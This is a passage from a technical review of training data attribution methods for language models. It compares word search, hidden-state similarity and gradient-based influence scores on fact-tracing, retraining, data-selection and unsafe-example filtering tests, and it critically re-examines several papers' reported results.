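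Jiao and colleagues' own table doesn't support their claim that data attribution "consistently outperforms" BM25 and RepSim in this test. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient dot product did worse than BM25 on both measures, and RepSim had much higher recall than LESS. On Llama 3.2 1B, RepSim also had higher recall than the dot product, DataInf and EK-FAC. Only the gradient cosine beat both baselines on every measure and model, and on the largest model it led RepSim by just 0.001 in recall and 0.005 in MRR.

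The small models' results also come from very few queries. The dataset sizes imply about 275 held-out prompts. Pythia-1B gave the false answer to 9.1% of them, which leaves at most about 25 queries, and Llama 3.2 1B gave it to 13.6%, or about 37. A difference as small as Pythia-1B's 0.493 against 0.500 could easily be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave the false answer to 43.6%, so its results are more reliable.

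Jiao and colleagues also ran these methods on their version of the older FTRACE-TREx test, where the shared wording remains. With Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 had a Recall@50 of 0.866, compared with 0.370 for RepSim, 0.257 for the gradient cosine and 0.013 for the dot product. BM25 consistently beat the attribution methods on this test. RepSim did not, although Jiao and colleagues say that it did. On Pythia-1B, the gradient cosine had a recall of 0.226, compared with 0.120 for RepSim.

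The drop in recall between the two setups exaggerates BM25's decline. In the older test, each query has ten correct examples, so a perfect method can rank all of them in the top 50. The new test has about 1,240 altered examples across 20 pairs, an average of 62 each. For a pair with 62 examples, even a perfect method could reach only about 81% recall in the top 50.

On MRR, however, the order changed mainly because the other methods improved. With Llama 3.1 8B, BM25's MRR was 0.850 in the older test and 0.826 in the new one, while RepSim's rose from 0.500 to 0.965 and the gradient cosine's from 0.465 to 0.970. But having more correct examples makes an early hit easier for every method, so BM25's nearly constant MRR probably hides a real decline. The results are good evidence that BM25's advantage depends on the type of test, but they don't show that gradients are better than hidden states.

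### Is an invented or corrupted fact a fair test?

When researchers add an invented fact or a false answer to the training data, they know where it came from, which they seldom know for a real fact. Llama 3.1 8B gave the false answers 43.6% of the time after training on DATE-LM's altered examples, compared with 1.9% without them. The altered examples as a group clearly caused most of these errors, but this comparison doesn't show how much each example contributed.

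The DATE-LM test, however, differs somewhat from fact tracing, which looks for the one document that contains a fact. None of the test's sources needs to state that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The model seems to have learned a broader pattern, answering "Canada" for Italian subjects, from dozens of examples. Finding the source of such a pattern is useful, for instance when a developer wants to trace a systematic error.

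False answers might also make gradient scores work unusually well. This is more likely to be because they give the gradients of all the altered examples a common direction, which the cosine can detect, than because they make the gradients large. A model that has learned that Caciocavallo is Italian does make a large error on the altered example at first, which produces a large gradient, whereas saturation may leave almost no gradient for a true fact. But if large gradients were the main advantage, the dot product should have benefited most, and it came last on Llama 3.1 8B.

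FTRACE-Synth has a different limitation. Its facts are random, so a passage can't give the model partial evidence for one of them. Real models often seem to use such evidence, as with the passages about other people called Alemayehu in the study by Chang and colleagues. Without partial evidence, the passages that support an answer are also the ones most likely to have taught it to the model. This cleanly tests whether a method can find a known source, but a high score doesn't mean that the method will find the most influential passages in ordinary text.

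FakeWiki's labels identify the articles the questions were based on, regardless of what led the model to its response. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier acknowledge that a high ranking is evidence that a document supports the response but does not prove that the document caused it.

Removing real sentences before training avoids the need for invented facts. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with facts from Wikipedia. With one training budget, the model trained on the full corpus got 11.6% of the test items right, while the model that never saw the relevant sentences got 4.8%. With another budget, the figures were 18.3% and 5.1%. This design requires an extra training run for each set of removed sentences, and it can identify only the group of sentences responsible.

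### Do gradient scores rely on shared words too?

Gradient scores often favour training examples with the same output as the query. Akyürek and colleagues noticed this and made their test harder by adding 100 examples with the same output to each list of candidates. *FASTTRACK* gives a clear example with the query "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in", whose answer is "Maryland". TracIn's second result was a sentence listing places where something is found, including Alabama, Florida and Maryland. "Maryland" was the blank to be filled in, but the sentence had nothing to do with the legal term.

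The gradient formula favours training examples with the same output because it includes the product of the two examples' errors. In the lighthouse example, that product made a passage labelled "Norway" a proponent and an equally similar passage labelled "Sweden" an opponent. A shared output can be a real source of influence, since a training step on "Maryland" makes that word more likely in similar contexts. BM25, by contrast, gives a higher score for the shared word whether or not training on it had any effect.

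Gradient scores can also depend on shared input words, most obviously in TracIn-WE, which adds up contributions from the words that appear in both texts. None of the tests above removes all of this overlap. In DATE-LM, the query and its correct sources share the false answer. In FTRACE-Synth, many queries share a number, a relation or the exact spelling of the output with their correct sources. In one error there, TracIn retrieved a sentence about an entity's original language for a query about another entity's diplomatic relations. Both had the answer "MMCDLX-entity".

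But matching the output can't explain most of TracIn's success on FTRACE-Synth. Choosing any example with the same answer gave a precision at 10 of only 30.4%. TracIn's candidates included 100 such examples, yet passages that stated the fact took 99.5% of its top ten places.

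## Which method finds the examples that change the model when removed or added?

In most retraining tests, the best gradient scores beat similarity scores at finding the examples behind a particular prediction. Gradient scores have no clear advantage for choosing new training data, and they are worse than a good trained classifier at recognising unsafe examples. When a training example shares a word with the query, that word may mislead the search, or it may be how the example influenced the model. Retraining the model without the example can help to show which is true, and it needs no labels for which passages state a fact.

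### Removing examples from text classifiers

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* includes one of the few removal tests of representer points on language data. The researchers fine-tuned a small BERT model on 50,000 online comments to recognise toxic ones, and picked 40 test comments, half of them toxic. For each test comment and each score, they removed the top 10 proponents, fine-tuned again, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class. They repeated this for the top 20, 30 and so on up to 100, retraining ten times at each size. They then did the same with opponents, whose removal should raise the probability. The paper reports 48,000 fine-tuning runs in total.

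The table gives the average change over all these sizes, for the comments and for a similar test on news articles in four topics.

| Score | Comments, proponents removed | Comments, opponents removed | News, proponents removed | News, opponents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, last layer | −0.008 | +0.014 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Representer points | −0.008 | +0.021 | −0.016 | +0.028 |
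| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | +0.023 | −0.021 | +0.028 |
| Word matching, weighted by loss | −0.067 | +0.063 | −0.090 | +0.072 |
| TracIn-WE | −0.100 | +0.149 | −0.166 | +0.130 |

The word-matching score replaces the similarity term in last-layer TracIn with TF-IDF, which, like BM25, gives more weight to rare shared words. The score keeps the loss terms of both examples.

The choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of formula. The three last-layer scores use different formulas, but on the comments, removing the top proponents of each lowered the probability by only about one percentage point, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points. Moving TracIn from the last layer to the word embeddings made the effect almost eight times as large. The test doesn't show that TracIn is better than an influence function at the embedding layer, because computing influence functions there would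 have taken too much compute.

In addition to the cancellation between training examples, last-layer scores depend too little on the query. On average, last-layer TracIn's top 100 comments included 49 of the top 100 by loss term alone, but only 22 of the top 100 by similarity alone. One training comment was among the 20 strongest proponents or opponents for 39 of the 40 test comments. Removing much the same examples for every query is unlikely to change one prediction in particular.

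Using all the layers avoids most of the effect of cancellation. In the small news classifier where the researchers had measured cancellation, removing the proponents TracIn found lowered the probability by 0.077 when it used the first layer, 0.016 when it used the last and 0.065 when it used all of them.

In a separate test, the researchers took 40 comments that BERT had misclassified by a small margin, removed the top 50 opponents of the correct label, and retrained the model. It then classified a comment correctly 73% of the time when the opponents were identified by a version of TracIn-WE that uses only the ten word positions with the largest gradients, and 33% of the time when they were identified by the last-layer influence function. Retraining with a new random seed and nothing removed corrected about 30% of the mistakes, so removing the opponents identified by the last-layer function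 made almost no difference.

The word-matching score did well on comments and news but poorly on MNLI, a set of 433,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Removing its top proponents there lowered the probability by only 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.020. Removing those chosen by the shortened TracIn-WE lowered it by 0.198, while removing those chosen by last-layer TracIn slightly raised it instead.

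In a toxic comment, single words often indicate the label, so a training comment with the same rare words is likely to have taught the model to associate those words with the label. In MNLI, the label depends on how the two sentences relate. "The dog is asleep" entails both "The dog is not awake" and "An animal is asleep", but the model needs to understand negation for the first and categories for the second. The word "dog" doesn't distinguish the two cases, and TF-IDF gives "not" very little weight because it is common.

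**Influence without shared words.** The researchers also restricted the search to the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment. After ordinary fine-tuning, no method found examples whose removal lowered the probability. Training comments apparently influenced this classifier partly through shared words, although leaving 90% of the data out of the search may also have excluded most of the influential examples.

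The result changed when the researchers kept the word embeddings fixed during fine-tuning. They reasoned that training can otherwise move the vectors of two synonyms apart, so that what the model learns about one word no longer applies to the other. With fixed embeddings, removing TracIn-WE's proponents lowered the probability by 0.018, compared with 0.008 for representer points. Most of TracIn-WE's effect came from the start and end tokens and other very common words, and it disappeared when the researchers left those out of the score.

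TracIn-WE's lead is less certain for other models. With RoBERTa on the same comments, removing the proponents found by TracIn-WE lowered the probability by 0.030, compared with 0.011 for the last-layer influence function. The paper calls this a significant improvement, but the standard deviations were 0.015 and 0.021. The removal tests cover only classifiers, not models that generate text.

### Retraining on random halves of the data

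The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the results of training on random subsets of the training data. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) used it to compare gradient methods with RepSim on language models in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters, on a small collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2, and BERT on three text classification tasks. For each task, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and fine-tuned five models on each half.

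SOURCE estimates how the final model would change if an example had less weight throughout training. Following that change exactly through every step would require storing the whole training run, so SOURCE divides the run into a few segments, usually three, and treats the average gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. It can then calculate how far an example moves the parameters in one segment and how much of that movement remains after the later ones. Later training undoes most of the movement in directions where the loss curves sharply. With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function. Using six checkpoints takes about six times as much compute as an influence function with EK-FAC.

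SOURCE had a higher LDS than RepSim, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions on all four language tasks, whether the scores came from one training run or were averaged over ten. Averaging greatly improved SOURCE and the influence functions. On RTE, a task similar to MNLI, Bae and colleagues also removed the examples that each method ranked highest, and BERT then got test cases wrong most often when the removed examples were those ranked highest by SOURCE.

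These results favour a gradient method that accounts for the training run, but they don't show that every gradient score beats RepSim. In two experiments on networks trained for only three epochs, influence functions did worse than TracIn. Neither network processed language, but the finding is relevant because developers often stop training language models before they converge.

RepSim can do badly on the LDS for two reasons. It can't identify harmful examples, as Bae and colleagues note. The LDS also sums scores over whole subsets, so errors on thousands of irrelevant examples count too.

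Suppose that only 10 of 10,000 training examples affect the model's prediction on a query, all equally. A similarity method gives those ten a score of 0.9 and gives the others scores that average about 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten would almost certainly rank highest, but the LDS would be only about 0.15 because the random variation in the other 9,990 scores adds up. A method can therefore have a low LDS and still find the most influential examples.

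*LoRIF* (2026), which also uses 100 half-size subsets, has results that fit this. It reports that methods with a higher LDS generally have a higher tail-patch score, and that RepSim deviates most from this trend. It suggests this may be because RepSim doesn't use gradients. The paper concludes that the tail-patch score can replace the LDS for models too large to retrain, but RepSim's deviation makes this doubtful when one of the methods is a similarity search.

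**Noise in the LDS.** Random differences between training runs limit the LDS that even a perfect method can reach. If V is the variance in a model's output due to the choice of subset, N is the variance due to random seeds, and the evaluator averages R runs per subset, the highest possible correlation is about:

√(V / (V + N/R))

When V and N are equal, the limit is 0.71 with one run per subset and 0.91 with five. Bae and colleagues found that the gradient methods' LDS rose when they used more runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise and provides banks of retrained results for others to use.

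Removing one example is the hardest case because the effect is so small. When Bae and colleagues used subsets that left out a single example, the LDS fell sharply for every method.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) evaluates methods on GPT-2 and WikiText-2 using losses that other researchers had already published for 100 random half-size subsets of the training data. Reusing these losses saves compute and makes papers easier to compare, but every comparison made this way depends on one very small model and the same 100 subsets. The paper also runs a removal test, with random removal as a control.

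### Removing the sources of a false answer

In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues ran a removal test on the models they had fine-tuned on altered facts. For each altered answer, they removed the ten training examples that a method ranked highest, fine-tuned again, and counted how often the model still gave the false answer. They used only prompts that had produced the false answer in all five runs before the removal, so the rate started at 100%.

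| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| RepSim | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| DataInf | 15.5% | 19.4% | – |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | – |

A lower rate is better. The gradient cosine was the only method that beat both BM25 and RepSim on all three models, but on Pythia-1B its lead over RepSim is smaller than the effect of one query, since there are at most about 25 queries. On Llama 3.1 8B, the dot product did worse than both baselines and LESS did worse than RepSim, although Jiao and colleagues conclude that data attribution outperforms the baselines.

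For Llama 3.1 8B, RepSim and the gradient cosine found almost the same share of altered examples in their top 50, but after removal the model still gave the false answer 20.2% of the time with RepSim and 1.0% with the gradient cosine. The gradient cosine may have ranked the altered examples that mattered most nearer the top. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because each figure appears to come from a single retrained model.

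Jiao and colleagues report no rate for retraining with nothing removed or with random examples removed, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret. Every method cut the rate by at least two thirds, even though there are about 62 altered examples for each pair of answers and removing ten leaves most of them in place. Because of how they chose the prompts, a second model trained on exactly the same data would probably give the false answer less often than the original.

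The same gap affects their removal test on the older FTRACE-TREx facts, where the aim is to make the model lose a correct answer. After they removed the top ten examples from each method, Llama 3.1 8B still got 29.3% of the facts right with LESS, 39.3% with BM25 and 40.0% with RepSim. LESS also did best on both small models, even though it had found only 3.6% of the supporting passages in its top 50, compared with 86.6% for BM25. Chang and colleagues also found that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most change the model's prediction of it. But if retraining alone accounts for most of the lost answers, the examples from LESS may have had little effect either.

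### Choosing data to add

Attribution scores can also help a developer choose training data. The developer supplies reference examples of the desired behaviour and adds the candidate examples that score highest against those references.

For fine-tuning, Jiao and colleagues used each method to choose 10,000 pairs from a set of 200,000 instructions and responses, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. The target test was MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) or BBH (varied reasoning tasks), and a small sample from that test was the reference. They also made three random selections.

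| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, three runs | 59.4 to 60.9 | 59.1 to 60.1 | 65.3 to 66.3 |
| Random, average | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

RDS+ is a version of RepSim that averages the hidden states of all the tokens and gives later tokens more weight.

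On MMLU, RepSim scored 2.8 points higher than the gradient cosine but only 0.3 points higher than the best random run. On GSM8K, RepSim scored lower than the random average. RDS+ scored higher than all three random runs on MMLU and BBH, which suggests a small benefit. The gradient cosine scored lower than all three random runs on MMLU and GSM8K.

Three random runs are too few to establish differences of this size. By a standard t-test at the 5% level, a single result would have to differ from the random average by about 3.7 points on MMLU, 2.5 on GSM8K and 2.9 on BBH. Only BM25 on BBH differs by that much, and it did worse than random. With 15 comparisons in the table, one such result could easily be chance. The comparison may also underestimate LESS, since its developers used three checkpoints and Jiao and colleagues used one.

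In the pretraining test, Jiao and colleagues started with a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on web text for 10,000 or 30,000 steps. Each method chose 100,000 texts from a pool of a million, using LAMBADA as the reference. LAMBADA is a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The model then trained on the chosen texts for 200 more steps, and the researchers averaged its accuracy over seven other tests.

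| Selection | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 |
| RepSim | 47.54 | 50.23 |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 |
| Classifier for educational text | 47.73 | 50.63 |

MATES trains a small BERT model to predict how much one training step on a text would change the loss on the reference set.

At each stage, all the results lie within about a point of each other. Repeating a run with another random seed changed the average by at most 0.1, so the differences between BM25, RepSim and the gradient cosine mean nothing. The gain over random selection is larger than this seed variation, but two details weaken it:

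- Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the scores to make the selected texts more varied, tried four noise levels, and reported the best one for each method. Random selection had no such setting to tune. With a badly chosen noise level, some methods did worse than random selection.
- After 10,000 steps, between 60% and 75% of each method's gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the other six tests, the scores barely moved.

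Better estimates of influence would probably not help much. Jiao and colleagues also selected texts by the measured effect of one training step on each, which is the effect MATES is designed to predict. After 30,000 steps, this gave an average of 50.36, below the classifier, which uses neither the model nor the reference set. This is probably because predicting the last word of a passage is a narrow goal, so the texts that help most with it may not help much with other tasks.

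The rankings also depend on which tests go into the average. DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* include two more tests than the paper. After 10,000 steps, RepSim ranks first and MATES fourth on the leaderboards, whereas MATES ranks first in the paper. As of July 2026, the leaderboards contained only the paper's own results and a placeholder entry called "test".

### Filtering out unsafe examples

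DATE-LM's filtering test measures how well each method finds unsafe examples hidden among ordinary conversations, using 10 to 30 unsafe examples as references. Some versions of the test also add refusals of harmful requests to the ordinary conversations. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above all the others and below 0.01 for a random order.

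The table shows averages over three sets of unsafe examples. The first four methods use Llama 3.1 8B. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are language models trained to recognise harmful content, and they don't use the studied model.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
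| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

RepSim is nearly perfect until the data includes refusals of harmful requests. In one unsafe example, a user asks how to convince people that a genocide never happened, and the response sets out a disinformation campaign. In one safe example, a user asks how to oppress women, and the response declines and explains why. Both begin with a harmful request and discuss violence or oppression in similar terms, so their hidden states can be close. But training on the first example teaches the model to comply, while the second teaches it to refuse. Jiao and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to style when the intent differs.

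A method that ranks the unsafe examples and the refusals above all the ordinary conversations, but can't tell the two apart, would score roughly the share of unsafe examples in the combined group. ToxicChat, one of the three sets, has 97 unsafe examples and 66 refusals, so such a method would score about 0.60. RepSim scored 0.602, so it seems to have confused the two almost completely. On the other two sets, RepSim scored 0.638 and 0.514, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for such a method, so it did pick up part of the difference.

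In principle, gradients should separate the two kinds of example better, because a step that makes refusal more likely should make compliance less likely. But most of the tokens in a response carry its subject and tone rather than the decision to comply. With Pythia-1B, gradient cosine's score on JailbreakBench, another of the three sets, fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.434 once the refusals were present. There were exceptions, such as ToxicChat, where the score rose from 0.106 to 0.362.

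WildGuard hardly changes because it was trained to judge whether a response is harmful. Its developers created one of the three test sets, XSTest-response, which may favour it. Without refusals, it scored 0.560 on ToxicChat, where RepSim reached 0.989.

These results depend on queries that pair a prompt with an unsafe response from the dataset. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe responses that Pythia-1B itself produced, all the gradient scores they tested fell sharply. For LESS on JailbreakBench, the score fell from 1.000 to 0.002, which is no better than chance. They blame noisy gradients from the model's own responses. This is a serious limitation because attribution normally starts from something the model has produced.

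Jiao and colleagues also tested retraining, using the version without refusals. For each of several methods, they removed the 30 examples it ranked highest and fine-tuned again. GPT-4o then rated the model's responses to harmful prompts. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B received the worst rating.

| Fine-tuning data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
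| No unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| Without RepSim's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Without WildGuard's top 30 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |

LESS was much worse than RepSim at recognising unsafe examples for this model, yet removing the examples it selected made the model safer. Removing them gave the lowest rate of worst ratings on all three sets and all three models, which would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good. LESS may have selected more influential examples, since the 30 examples that most resemble the reference set need not be the 30 that do most to make the model comply.

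The individual figures are still very noisy. Removing the examples RepSim chose raised the rate on JailbreakBench from 60.0% to 74.0%, although nearly all of those examples must have been unsafe. Removing the examples LESS chose made the model look safer on ToxicChat than training with no unsafe examples. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 10 to 30 prompts, with five responses to each. LESS's lead was also less consistent on GPT-4o's average rating, where it was clearly best in five of the nine cases.

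## Can a cheap search stand in for a gradient score?

Gradient scores often find more influential examples than a search does, but they need far more compute and storage. A search could replace them if it ranked the training examples in much the same order. If not, it might still narrow the corpus to a short list for a gradient method to score. Direct comparisons show that the two rankings overlap more than they would by chance, but not enough for one to replace the other. They also show that a short list can miss most of the influential examples.

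### What each method computes and stores

A forward pass runs a text through a model and produces its hidden states. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

| Method | Computation for each training example | Storage for each training example | New pass over the data for a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Counting words | Word counts | No |
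| Separate encoder | One forward pass through the encoder | One vector (384 numbers for GTE-Small) | No |
| RepSim | One forward pass through the studied model | One hidden state (896 numbers for Qwen2.5-0.5B) | Yes |
| Representer points | One forward pass, plus a share of refitting the last layer | Last-layer features and errors for every token | Yes |
| TracIn | One forward and one backward pass at every checkpoint | One gradient per checkpoint, usually projected | Yes |
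| Influence function | One forward and one backward pass, plus a share of estimating the Hessian | One projected gradient, or nothing if the program recomputes it for new queries | Yes |

Jiao and colleagues estimated the total compute for their pretraining test in DATE-LM, where each method chose 100,000 texts from a million. It was about 1 times the baseline for BM25, 4.3 times for RepSim and 11 times for the gradient cosine. These figures fit a simple count in which the baseline is the compute used to train on the chosen texts, equivalent to 300,000 forward passes. Scoring with RepSim adds a million forward passes, or 3.3 times the baseline, and scoring with the gradient cosine adds the equivalent of three million, or 10 times.

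Storage is also a serious obstacle for a whole pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues' 87-terabyte index of projected gradients for C4 uses about 260 kilobytes per passage. The average passage has about 440 tokens, or roughly two kilobytes of text, so its projected gradient takes up more than a hundred times as much space. Shorter vectors would reduce storage and search time proportionally, but would lose some accuracy.

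A program can avoid storing gradients by recomputing them for each new set of queries, but this soon takes a lot of computing time. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC influence functions on OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Scoring 100,000 documents for a single prompt took about an hour on 16 V100 graphics cards. They estimate that 1,000 prompts and a billion documents would take about 20 days on 1,024 newer H200 cards. That seems to be a hundred times too low, because the job would take about 2,000 days if the work grows in proportion to the numbers of prompts and documents, and an H200 is 3.27 times as fast as a V100, as they assume.

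### Do the methods agree on a ranking?

In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared how different methods rank training examples for BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews or the relation between two sentences. They scored 500 training examples for each of 100 test inputs and calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of methods. Gradient scores with and without the Hessian ranked the examples similarly, but gradient scores correlated only modestly with similarity scores.

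Those different rankings still led to similar results in a removal test on sentiment. After the researchers removed the 500 top-ranked examples for a test input and retrained, the probability of the originally predicted class fell by an average of 0.54 for Euclidean distance, 0.53 for the influence function and 0.49 for representer points. Removing random examples lowered it by 0.02. One likely reason for the similar results is that thousands of reviews can have much the same effect on the model, so two methods can choose different reviews and both find influential ones.

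On sentence pairs, the influence function did better than Euclidean distance, with a fall of 0.41 compared with 0.27. But when the researchers removed only 50 pairs, Euclidean distance did better, with a fall of 0.10 compared with 0.04. All the gradient scores in these removal tests used only the last layer, which is often a poor place to measure influence, so the tests may understate how well gradient scores can work.

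Schoenegger and Roth made a similar comparison on 35 fine-tuned language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each one, they applied 12 methods to 1,000 random documents from the fine-tuning data and measured agreement in three ways:

- **Functional alignment** is the rank correlation between two methods' scores for all the documents, averaged over the queries.
- **Representational alignment** is the extent to which two methods treat the same documents as similar to each other. If the rows of X and Y are the two methods' centred vectors for the same documents, the main measure is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1.
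- **Cross-method predictability** is how accurately one method's scores predict which of two documents the other method ranks higher. For each query, the researchers fit a logistic regression to 1,600 random pairs of documents and test it on another 400. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

The methods fell into families according to the information they use. Gradient rankings and embedding rankings hardly correlated. Pairwise accuracy was reliably above 0.75 only between methods in the same family, and even then not for every pair. For example, on a general instruction dataset, gradients adjusted for the Adam optimiser predicted the order given by a Hessian-based score only 56% of the time. Across families, only word-based methods and separate encoders predicted each other with an accuracy above 0.65.

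The third measure is closely related to the first. The regression has one weight and no constant term, so for each query it can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy is therefore about (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. τ is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a τ of 0.5 or −0.5, and an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.3 or −0.3.

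This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Schoenegger and Roth argue that two methods can agree on which of two examples matters more even when their full rankings don't correlate, and that this may explain why different methods often perform equally well. For example, they found high predictability but negligible rank correlation between plain gradient scores and the Hessian-based score. If accuracy depends only on the size of τ, that combination can arise when the methods rank documents similarly for some queries and in opposite orders for others, so the correlations average out to almost zero. The regression can distinguish these cases because it uses the second method's ranking for that query, which someone hoping to avoid running the more compute-intensive method would not have.

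They also compared lists of nearest neighbours by hand to see what each method's matches were based on. Repeated instructions and invented personas in the prompts often led BM25 to poor matches. Gradients, hidden states and encoders more often grouped examples by the kind of response. For example, some of the lists from these methods put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about a model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated.

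Anders and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about BM25 and influence functions. They had six models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, complete 100 prompts, and then ranked 100,000 documents for each completion with both methods. For OLMo2-1B, 11% of the documents in BM25's top 100 were also in the top 100 from influence functions, compared with 0.1% expected for two unrelated rankings.

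The agreement was also uneven. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were in the influence function's top 1,000, while 28% of the influence function's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000. So documents that match the query's words tend to have high influence scores, but many high-scoring documents don't match the words well. For a prompt about opening locked doors, BM25 ranked an irrelevant document about Scrum (a way of organising software projects) 3rd, while the influence function ranked it 9,772nd.

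The two studies measure different parts of the ranking. Anders and colleagues looked mainly at the top, and rejected the Spearman correlation because documents further down dominate it. If two methods chose the same top 100 out of 100,000 documents and ordered the rest at random, their Spearman correlation would be only about 0.003, even though they agreed perfectly on the documents a user would read. Schoenegger and Roth's samples of 1,000 random documents may also include few that matter for a given query. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they found weak agreement between families even with a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

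The two studies also use different gradient scores. Anders and colleagues found that the overlap with BM25 fell from 11% to 1% when they replaced EK-FAC with a plain gradient dot product. Three of Schoenegger and Roth's four gradient scores don't use the Hessian, and the fourth uses the simpler approximation from *DataInf*. Schoenegger and Roth's fine-tuning data is also full of templates that can skew the results of a word search.

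The two sets of results are compatible. An overlap of 11% is over a hundred times what chance would produce, but 89 of the 100 most influential documents are still missing from the search's top 100. Neither study tested the rankings by retraining, so we can't tell which method is right when they disagree.

### Filtering by search before scoring by gradient

A common shortcut, which Grosse and colleagues tried, is to run a search first and compute gradient scores only for its top results. The gradient step can only reorder those results, so it can't recover anything the search left out. In the lighthouse example, a BM25 filter that kept only two passages would discard the ferry timetable, which influenced the model most.

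The results of Anders and colleagues for OLMo2-1B show how much a BM25 filter would lose:

| Documents BM25 keeps, out of 100,000 | Share of the influence function's top 100 kept | Share a random filter would keep |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 1% |
| 20,000 | About 65% | 20% |

A filter that saves 99% of the gradient computation therefore misses 72% of the documents that the influence function would rank highest, and one that saves 80% misses about a third.

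Anders and colleagues also tested filtering directly. They mixed one method's top 100 documents with 100 random ones and used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the other method separated the two groups. This area is the probability that the other method scores a top document above a random one, so random scoring would give 0.5. It was 0.83 when the influence function scored BM25's top documents and 0.63 when BM25 scored the influence function's.

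The 0.63 may be too low, because the researchers pooled the scores from all the queries and BM25 gives every document a higher score when the query is long. Linear interpolation between the overlap figures in the table suggests about 0.75 for a single query. Even at that level, BM25 would miss many influential documents.

Anders and colleagues conclude that filtering with BM25 and refining with an influence function offers a good compromise between computation and accuracy. The evidence supports the refining step better than the filtering step. An influence function can remove poor matches from a list of search results, such as the document about Scrum. But the filter has already removed most of the documents with the most influence, so the procedure is poorly suited to finding them.

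Filtering can still improve a gradient score's top results by removing outliers with misleading gradients, even as it lowers the number of influential examples found. Such outliers are more common in large collections.

Checking what a filter missed is hard. A user could compute gradient scores for a random sample of the discarded documents, but influential documents are rare. If BM25 keeps 1,000 of 100,000 documents, 72 of the influence function's top 100 are among the other 99,000. A random sample of 1,000 discarded documents would contain fewer than one of those 72 on average. Adding the search score to the gradient score, as Akyürek and colleagues did with embeddings and TracIn, keeps every document in consideration but saves no compute, because it requires both scores for every document.

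Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a filter from the same family as the final method. For gradient scores, that could mean using gradients from a smaller model, as Sun and colleagues did to select data for larger models. But Schoenegger and Roth compared methods on the same model, so they didn't test how closely a small model's gradients match a large model's. Chang and colleagues didn't filter, but with the same vector and passage lengths, their approach would need about 540 terabytes for every trillion tokens.

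At that scale, exact word matching is much more practical. OLMoTrace (2025) traces the responses of OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model, to training data of several trillion tokens. According to Anders and colleagues, it retrieves documents that contain text from the response using infini-gram, an index for finding exact strings in very large corpora, then ranks them with BM25, all in real time. A match proves that the wording was in the training data, which a gradient score or an embedding can't do, but not that the model learned it from that document. Exact matching also can't find paraphrases.

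Anders and colleagues cite OLMoTrace's developers, who reported "fairly high agreement with human judgement on topical relevance" for the BM25 ranking. But being on the same subject as the response doesn't imply that a document influenced the model. Anders and colleagues propose adding influence scores to tools like OLMoTrace, but they tested only BM25 and left infini-gram for future work. Infini-gram requires an exact match, which is stricter than shared words, so a filter based on it could lose even more of the influential documents.

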